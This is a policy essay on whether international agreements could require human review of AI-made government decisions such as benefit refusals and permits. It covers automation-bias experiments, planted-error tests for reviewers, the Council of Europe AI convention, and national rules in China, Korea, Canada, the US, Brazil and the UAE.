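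Other research gives less reason to expect a race to the bottom. Im and McLaren (2021) point out that labour rights can move income from a foreign company to local workers. When more employers are foreign, a government that strengthens those rights takes less from its own citizens, so globalisation could push standards up as well as down. They found no strong evidence of an effect in their preliminary empirical work. They also note that strong labour rights may attract some investors, for instance by helping to produce a skilled workforce. Human review might also attract a company that fears a wrongful refusal, since the company could prefer a country where a person can correct the mistake in a week to one where software decides in a minute and nobody can change the result.

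Countries' standards can move together because governments copy each other's ideas, or because a recession leads them all to cut their inspectors. Spatial methods try to separate such causes from competition but can't do so perfectly, which weakens the statistical evidence. The comparison with labour standards is also imperfect, because they apply to the companies that governments want to attract, whereas most human-decision rules protect people who won't move elsewhere.

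### What made the difference

The anti-bribery convention covers almost 90% of outgoing investment, but business still went to companies outside it. In Vietnam, companies from Taiwan and Singapore, which are not members, could replace member-country companies that stayed away. These outsiders mattered because they competed for the same business in the same market. A pact on factory permits would have the same weakness if even one nearby rival country stayed out.

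Governments enforce a rule more readily when they profit from it. A government that collects a top-up tax has more money to spend. If it convicts a big exporter, the country may lose contracts abroad, which helps explain why so many parties to the convention have never punished anyone. Human review is more like prosecution, because the government pays the reviewers and the benefit goes mostly to claimants. Fees like the one for medical devices could change this, but only for decisions that companies need to use abroad.

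Political pressure can stop countries from enforcing an agreement even when enforcement raises revenue. Members of the minimum tax agreement could have gone on taxing American companies' undertaxed profits, but they gave that up when the United States threatened to retaliate. The anti-bribery convention gave its members no comparable way to respond when the United States paused its prosecutions. In both cases the other members kept the rules for themselves and let the strongest economy make an exception. This preserved much of the regime but left their companies facing the competitor they worried about most.

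Belgium improved its bribery law without punishing any company, and the labour study found that countries competed mainly on enforcement. If a human-decision pact checked only its members' statutes, Sweden would fail for not promising a human reviewer, while a country that promised one but gave the reviewer only 96 seconds would pass.

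## Can other governments check that a human really decided?

Other governments mostly can't check this at present. They can read a country's statute, but they can't see how long an official looked at a refusal or whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. The Council of Europe's AI convention wouldn't give them a way to find out. The most informative check would be to plant mistakes among the software's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. This would be fairly easy for benefit claims but much harder for factory permits, which are what governments compete over.

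### Why nobody abroad would notice

A country can leave its law unchanged while each reviewer's caseload triples. This mostly hurts its own residents, who may not realise that nobody read their file and, if they do, have no reason to tell a foreign ministry. Foreign investors are in closer touch with their own governments, but a company that got its permit in a week won't complain that the official only glanced at the plans. Inspectors from another country can't simply ask for the files, because the files contain personal data and trade secrets.

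More and more rules depend on this kind of review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as now US policymakers' default safeguard when government uses AI, but doubts that it keeps anyone accountable.

An authority may not even know how good its own reviewers are. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Applying this demanding standard requires knowing how the decisions would have turned out without the reviewer, which a signature can't show.

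It is hard to prove even in a single case that a reviewer deferred too much to a machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. Proof is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answer for some tasks, such as judging whether an output is fair.

### What experiments have found

The early research dealt with much simpler software than authorities can buy today. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the software, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look supervised, which helps agencies and their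 suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

Green also discusses an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk scores. Staff who screened calls about child abuse were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had the caller's account to go on, which an official who sees only a name, a result and a button does not have.

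Later experiments suggest that people follow algorithms selectively. In Dutch studies published in 2023, members of the public judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, but they were readier to accept a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Dutch civil servants didn't show this bias in a later, similar test, possibly because a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents claiming childcare benefits had just made them alert to it. Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system followed its advice when it matched their own judgement, according to *'Just like I thought'*.

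In mid-2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants chose between applicants for a job or a loan, in 12 pairs. About a third chose unaided. The others saw advice from a model that either ignored gender and nationality or used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the second kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

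The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose unaided tended to favour women, but those who used the discriminatory model tended to favour men. Yet even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. So reviewers can overrule software often and still be influenced by its bias.

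The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from this experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. That seems right for the set-up tested, but the participants came from the private sector and the models were small statistical ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a benefits officer reading a page of reasons from a 2026 language model.

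Such a page may be harder to question than a score. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding organisations accountable for language-model applications, reports repeated warnings that reviewers slip into "ceremonial sign-off" when they are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. It adds that researchers have mostly evaluated oversight under simulated conditions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge answers when they can see the output of an AI system they know is usually but not always right.

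That problem will probably grow as AI improves. If software gets one case in 500 wrong, an official who handles 100 cases a day will see about one mistake a week and have to spot it among 499 correct results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. They have about four minutes to check more than a dozen of these, in files that average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less.

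Worledge and colleagues then built a language-model assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passage or table it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many documents.

This compares people with and without AI, but judging a human-decision requirement means comparing AI with and without people. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) comes closer, by comparing AI-assisted social science with and without checkpoints where a person could stop the work. Without the checkpoints, the system carried weak designs and infeasible analyses forward as if they were ready to publish. People at the checkpoints caught many of these problems early, though not all. The checkpoints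 helped most with a little-known historical dataset that was unfamiliar to the AI. Human reviewers might similarly help an authority most with unusual claims, but an official with 100 files has far less time than researchers checking a study.

### Would training, time or pay fix it?

A minister whose reviewers performed badly would probably reply that the reviewers needed more training, more time and a better reason to care. Amoroso makes similar recommendations.

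Time very likely affects how well people review cases. The law students who assessed the Los Angeles cases for the audit took 14.1 minutes on average, about three and a half times as long as the court's attorneys. The court gets up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so working at the students' pace would take roughly 5,000 more hours. But nobody tested whether the same attorneys would do better with more time. Even with detailed guidelines, the students agreed with each other in only 88% of cases on the requirement about the date of the last payment.

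The evidence on pay is less promising. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check carbon dioxide figures taken from company reports. Each figure came with a suggestion presented as an AI system's but scripted by the researchers. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. But a bonus for online piecework is a small incentive, and an official whose promotion depended on catching mistakes might behave differently.

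The effort a correction took mattered more. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. An authority that makes officials write a page to overturn a refusal, but lets them confirm one with a click, should therefore expect to miss mistakes. This imbalance would be cheap to fix, and an inspector could spot it by watching one official use the system for ten minutes.

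Training is the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments tested a proper course. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which was much less than a course, didn't make participants any less likely to follow the discriminatory model. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, so choosing sceptical reviewers might do more than training enthusiastic ones. But scepticism could backfire where the software is nearly always right, as it did for the Italian and German professionals who lost money by ignoring good advice.

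Explanations had no effect on how much the Dutch police officers trusted the advice, and Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. Pointing reviewers to the evidence seems to work better, because they can check it themselves.

Reviewers do better when they can quickly compare a system's output with the documents and correct it without extra work, but there is little evidence so far that bonuses or warnings help much. If a treaty only required members to train their reviewers, a government could comply by showing them a one-hour video.

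A better approach is to measure the results of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, recommends testing oversight and not relying on it where tests show it fails to prevent harm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Both are about European law, but the case for testing is even stronger in an international pact, because its members can't watch each other's offices.

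### What an inspector could measure

| Indicator | What a bad result suggests | How an authority could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Reviewers have no time to read the file | Leave files open on the screen after deciding |
| Share of outputs overturned | Reviewers confirm everything | Set a quota, or count corrections of trivial details |
| Reasons recorded | Nobody considered the individual case | Have a language model write the reasons |
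| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss mistakes | Warn staff, plant easy errors, or send the test files to the best reviewers |

The average time spent per case can disprove an authority's claim that officials read each file in full, since nobody can read 55 pages in 96 seconds. But an average can hide differences between cases. An office might spend an hour on a few difficult files and two seconds on each of the others. Inspectors should therefore ask for the times by type of case and compare them with how long an independent person needs for the same files.

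If officials overturn few of the software's outputs, that may only mean the software is good. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that a high share of overturned outputs also proves little, because its participants rejected a lot of advice without making better choices. Inspectors would need to know how many of the overturned outputs were wrong.

Written reasons used to be decent evidence that an official had decided a case, because inventing a specific paragraph for each of 300 cases took work. Officials can now have a language model do it with almost no effort. Inspectors could instead have officials record their own decision on a random sample of files, say one in 50, before they see the software's answer. Officials couldn't then copy that answer, though they could still consult another system.

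Planting errors in case files comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice. In a benefits office, the test files should belong to invented claimants, so that no real person loses money if a reviewer misses the error.

### Planting 200 mistakes

Suppose a national supervisor mixes 200 invented claims into a benefits office's work over a year, each with a wrong refusal that appears to come from the software. The reviewers catch 60 of these refusals, or 30%.

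Luck plays some part in this figure. With 200 other mistakes of the same kind, the same reviewers might have caught 52 or 67. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives the range of catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.06

So the reviewers' true rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. If the pact required members to catch at least half of the planted errors, this office would clearly have failed. If it had caught 90 of the 200, the interval would be 38% to 52%, and the inspectors couldn't be confident that it had fallen short. A smaller test would give a wider interval. An office that caught 15 of 50 would also have a rate of 30%, but its interval would be about 17% to 43%.

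The formula treats the 200 results as independent. If only ten reviewers handled all the test files, the results would depend heavily on those ten people, and the uncertainty about the office as a whole would be larger than the formula gives.

A catch rate also means little without a matching test on correct refusals. Suppose the supervisor plants 200 correct refusals too, and the reviewers overturn 60 of them. They are as likely to overturn a correct refusal as a wrong one, so their 30% catch rate is no better than guessing. This test also exposes an authority that has told its staff to overturn a fixed share of cases.

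How many mistakes officials catch depends on which ones the supervisor plants. Most officials would notice that the software had recorded a woman as a man, but fewer would notice that it had counted a waiter's irregular tips twice. A government that chose its own test could pass by planting only obvious mistakes. Two countries' results are comparable only if their tests are about equally hard, but their benefit rules differ too much for them to use the same files. The supervisor could also submit the same claim under different names, because the Dutch results suggest that some reviewers will accept a wrong refusal more readily when it fits a stereotype.

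Planting errors doesn't work where people disagree about the right answer. The supervisor can plant a wrong income figure, but can't plant a wrong judgement about whether a candidate is "suitable" for a civil service post unless the judgement is so absurd that nobody would defend it.

The office might also pass by using a second AI system to check the first. Its officials could catch 190 of the 200 errors by clicking on whatever the second system had flagged. That would prevent mistakes, but the officials would be deferring to the second system instead of the first. The supervisor could run part of the test with the second system switched off, which would show what the officials can do without it but not how they normally work.

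### What the convention provides

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) has three articles on following up on what governments do, and none of them mentions human review.

Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, where governments consult each other about how to apply the treaty. They can identify problems, make specific recommendations, hold public hearings and consider additions to the text. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

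Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. If the convention took effect on 1 May 2027, the first reports would probably be due by 1 May 2029. Each government writes its own report on "the activities undertaken" to apply the treaty to public authorities and companies. A ministry could describe new guidelines and training programmes without saying how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

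The conference decides on the format, though, so it could ask for test results. It would have to do this under its rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus, so a reluctant government could refuse to agree to any rules that didn't let it block the request. A country without human review could also leave that part blank and still comply.

Article 26 is more promising because it requires each party to have at least one body that supervises compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A national supervisor can open files that foreign inspectors can't, and it could run the planted-error test without personal data leaving the country. But it supervises the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", meaning in the form its own government has chosen, so if national law doesn't require a human reviewer, the supervisor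 has no reviewers to test.

No article lets other governments or an international body inspect an authority. Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the treaty to negotiate or settle the matter by other peaceful means, but no court can impose an answer, and there are no fines. The conference can restrict a country's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled it for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, but a country would not be expelled for having overworked benefits officers. Governments can't be fined under the anti-bribery convention either, but foreign reviewers visit and their findings are published.

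### What a checkable commitment would add

Governments that wanted to check each other could write a separate protocol for those willing to join. Amending the convention would be slower, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

The protocol would first have to turn the promise into something an inspector can observe. "Appropriate human oversight" is too vague. A member could instead promise that an official will reconsider every refused claim on request, that she will see all the documents the software used, and that overturning a refusal will take her no more steps than confirming it. Inspectors could verify most of this in an afternoon at the official's desk.

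Each national supervisor would then run the planted-error test. Experts from other members would help write the test files and choose the dates, so that no government controlled its own test. The supervisor would publish how many errors it planted, how many the reviewers caught and how many correct refusals they overturned. It should do this every year, because a pact can collapse if cheating takes three years to come to light, even if it would have survived finding out within one.

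Such a test would cost about €35,000 for each type of decision, compared with €13.3 million a year for prior approval in the earlier example. This assumes that a specialist needs two hours to write each of the 400 files and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, which comes to under 900 hours of work at €40 an hour. A government that refused to pay so little would give its partners a reason to be suspicious.

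The members would also need to agree in advance on what happens when an office fails the test. An office that failed once might get a year to hire staff and take the test again. That would suit a government that had let its caseloads gradually rise, and a government that was cheating would keep its advantage for at most another year, as long as a second failure had real consequences.

All this works best for decisions that authorities make in large numbers, such as those on benefit claims, but countries hardly compete over these. A ministry that decides 60 factory permits a year would soon notice that an invented factory had no site. Inspectors could instead plant mistakes in the software's assessment of real applications and correct them before the ministry issued its decision, but they could hardly do this more than ten times a year. If officials caught three of the ten mistakes, the true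 rate at which they catch mistakes could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

To check permit decisions, inspectors would have to read complete files and question the officials who signed the permits. The file for a factory permit would contain the company's plans, and an inspector might work for a government that had hoped to attract the same factory. Members could send inspectors only from countries that weren't competing for the project, or use permanent staff who answer to no member government.

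## Would the governments that matter most join?

The governments that matter most probably would not join a commitment that required an official to approve every decision before it took effect. The United States opposes new international bodies for AI, and the United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government's work to AI that acts by itself. The American and Chinese governments both supported human control in November 2026, but they were talking about weapons and AI in general, not visas or pensions. Governments are more likely to accept a smaller promise, that a person will reconsider a serious refusal on request, because several of them already have similar rules.

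Which governments matter depends on the decision. A European country that wants software engineers competes with the United States, Canada and the Emirates to issue work visas quickly. If its engineers mostly leave for California, a visa pact without the United States would leave most of its competitive disadvantage in place. When the same country tries to attract a battery maker, its main rival may be a neighboring country. A government worried about national power will look first at the United States and China.

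### Rules outside Europe

China has a rule that resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests. They can also refuse to let software make such a decision alone. Much of Article 24 concerns business practices, such as unjustifiably charging customers different prices, but it also applies to state bodies, because Article 33 applies the whole law to them unless the special rules for state bodies differ, and those rules don't address automated decisions.

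As written, Article 24 is stricter than the GDPR because it has no exception for decisions that another law authorises, but weaker because software may decide alone until somebody objects. Enforcement is the bigger doubt. When a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities can order it to stop. A claimant can sue if an authority rejects her request, but both the authority and the Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

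South Korea's General Act on Public Administration (2021) is close to the German model. Article 20 lets an authority issue decisions through a fully automated system, including AI, if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Since March 2024, Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them and have a person decide again. But that right doesn't cover decisions made under Article 20, so someone whose claim is refused under that article must rely on ordinary administrative appeals. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact systems, including those that decide who qualifies for public services, but this means supervising the system, not reviewing each claim.

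Canada ties human involvement to how much harm a system could do. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires a person to make the final decision only for systems at the two higher of its four impact levels. Departments themselves fill in the questionnaire that sets the level, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it.

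A system reaches the third level, where a person must make the final decision, when it scores more than half of the possible risk points. But if the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, 15% is deducted from the system's risk score. A system at 55% would therefore drop to the second level, and this requirement would no longer apply.

The directive deals well with nominal review. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't escape them by having someone click "confirm" every 96 seconds, as a European city might try to do with Article 22. It must still give notice, explain the decision and train its staff.

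The directive gives people less protection after a refusal. Departments must tell them about "any applicable recourse options that are available to them", but this creates no new right to a human reviewer. The directive also covers only federal institutions, so it wouldn't help a tenant claiming a housing benefit from a province or city. The government can rewrite the directive without a vote in Parliament. The government plans to review it every two years, and GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives late spring 2025 as the target for publishing the fourth review.

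American federal guidance is closer to a right of later human review than American diplomacy suggests. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Agencies that use such systems must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

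The memo replaced one from the Biden administration, which had also told agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump administration dropped the opt-out but kept the review, which a future president could also drop. The memo doesn't cover national security systems or decisions made by the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of the welfare system.

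Brazil came close to requiring human review and then decided against it. Its 2018 data protection law originally required a person to review solely automated decisions on request. President Michel Temer removed the reference to a person that December, before the law took effect. Congress put it back in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. He said human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would make credit scarcer for consumers, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

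None of these reasons concerned public administration, but the veto applied there as well. Article 20 still gives Brazilians a right to have automated decisions reviewed, including those made by public bodies, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be human. So when INSS's software refused Josélia de Brito her pension, Article 20 would have allowed a second program to review the refusal. The argument about start-ups was weak even for companies, because Congress's text would have let the data protection authority take an organisation's size into account. In December 2024 the Senate voted for an AI bill that included a right to human review of high-risk decisions.

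### An Emirati plan for autonomous government

The United Arab Emirates has announced the opposite goal. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the federal government aims to move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government expects lower costs and faster services, and wants to be the first in the world to do this on a large scale.

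The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they carry out the plan. A minister who added a human check to visa refusals would therefore slow down work that counts toward her own assessment.

It is unclear how many decisions about individuals the plan covers. Half of a government's operations could include a lot of filing and forwarding, and Sheikh Mohammed also spoke of AI as a partner that would "support decisions". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, from May 2026, is less ambiguous and describes systems "making decisions independently". Neither announcement mentions human review.

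The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law requires companies to involve a person in reviewing an automated decision if the individual affected asks. But it exempts government authorities, so a resident cannot use it to demand a human reviewer from the ministry that handles her visa.

The Emirates would almost certainly reject prior approval because it would defeat the purpose of the programme. Later review would be much easier to accept, because the software could still issue every decision within seconds and officials would reopen only the disputed ones.

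### Where a common minimum already exists

| Government | May software decide alone? | Is there human review afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, unless the person objects | On paper, through the right to refuse a solely automated decision |
| South Korea | Yes, if a statute allows it and there is no discretion | Ordinary appeals only |
| Canada (federal) | Yes, at the two lower impact levels | Only through existing recourse |
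| United States (federal) | Yes | Yes for high-impact systems, "when appropriate" |
| Brazil | Yes | A right to review, but not by a person |
| United Arab Emirates (federal) | Yes | Companies must offer it; the data protection law exempts government |

None of the six has a general ban on solely automated decisions, so a pact that demanded prior approval everywhere would require a large change from all of them. Most of them, along with the EU and Britain, share the idea that someone refused by software should be able to find out why and ask for a review, but they differ on whether a person has to carry out that review.

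Suppose a pact required only that anyone refused something important by a public authority's software can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and that an official with the power to change it must then do so. Canada would have to specify that recourse includes such an official. The United States would have to delete "when appropriate" from its memo and persuade the states to follow. Brazil could restore the sentence Bolsonaro vetoed, Korea could remove an exemption, and the Emirates could extend to ministries the rule they already apply to companies. China's statute would need little change, but its authorities and courts would have to treat it very differently.

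These amendments are small and would be cheap to carry out. In the earlier example, later review costs €0.48 per decision, compared with €6.67 for prior approval, so cost is a poor excuse for refusing. A government might still refuse because it doesn't want foreigners telling it how to run its offices, or doesn't want its citizens to have the right.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

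The United States and China have gone furthest on weapons. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul attended by nearly 100 countries adopted a non-binding text on keeping humans in control of actions involving nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle two months later. China may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the Seoul text more than to the principle.

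After Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the pledge has "nothing to do with competition". The two armies are rivals, but he has a point. Each country is safer if a software error can't launch the other's missiles, and neither gains much from being able to start a war by accident. So both can want humans involved, much as in the assurance game. Visa decisions carry no such shared danger, since Americans would be no less safe if China let software refuse every work permit.

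The leaders' statements about AI in general were vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's official account as saying that the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". Trump said they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

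A government could honour all these statements without employing a single human reviewer. If benefits software refuses claims exactly as the ministry intends, and the ministry can switch it off at any time, the software is under human control even though claimants have nobody to talk to. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has its own reason to control AI tightly, because autonomous machines could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That is a good reason to believe China's promise about control, but not to expect China to support a human-decision requirement, which helps individuals challenge the state.

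### The Manchester Compact

Britain is preparing a broader agreement. It will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
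- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction, so the compact is mostly about the companies that build the most powerful systems. None of the guardrails covers government decisions about individuals. The words "step in" in the first guardrail could cover an official overturning a refusal, but nobody seems to have proposed that.

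The G20 would be a reasonable place to propose such a commitment. China, South Korea, Canada, the United States and Brazil all belong, although the United Arab Emirates does not. Britain could offer its 2025 law, which kept human intervention on request, as a model. But the group cannot compel its members, and they accepted non-binding language on "human determination" in 2019 with little visible effect on their benefits offices.

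American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that in September the White House set out to press other G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham also faces China's ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. A promise of later review might avoid the American objection, because national courts and ombudsmen could enforce it without a new institution. But Burnham would be adding it to an agreement that is already hard to get, and it would probably be the first demand he dropped.

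### A strict rule among few states or a weak one among many?

The best argument for starting with a few states is that they could agree to a strict pact that would change what they do. It might require human approval of important decisions before they take effect and regular tests of whether reviewers catch mistakes. These states could choose partners whose courts and supervisors they trust, and if they had large markets, they could charge for rechecking licences that outsiders' software had issued. Other countries could join later on the same terms. Including every country from the start tends to weaken the text, and even a weak text may not bring everyone in. Negotiators on the Council of Europe's AI convention gave up human review, reportedly in part to win over the United States, which has signed the convention but not ratified it.

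One argument for broad membership is that it would protect people whom a small club would leave out. A modest rule that included Brazil would promise a human reviewer to everyone who appeals against an automatic refusal by INSS, which a strict European pact would not do. Broad membership would also include more of the rivals that governments worry about. The airline passenger rule shows that a short, specific clause can reach 193 countries, although they may opt out.

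A strict rule needs broad membership far more than a weak one does to reduce the competitive penalty, and is much less likely to get it. Suppose the country in the earlier example, which loses €5 million a year to faster rivals because it uses prior approval, joins a strict pact whose members account for 20% of its competition. The pact would save it at most €1 million a year. If the country used later review instead, its software could answer everyone as quickly as its rivals' does, so it would lose very little to them even without a pact.

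A broad agreement on human review after a decision would still be worth having. It would make the right to review harder to repeal quietly and extend it to people whose own governments don't provide it. Governments that compete mainly with each other, such as EU members trying to attract the same factory, could also agree to require prior human approval for factory permits without waiting for the United States or China.

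The broad rule can be modest, but it has to be specific. The United States would probably ask for the words "when appropriate", which already appear in its own memo. Accepting them would be a mistake, because federal agencies would change nothing and every other member would gain the right to decide that a human reviewer was not appropriate.
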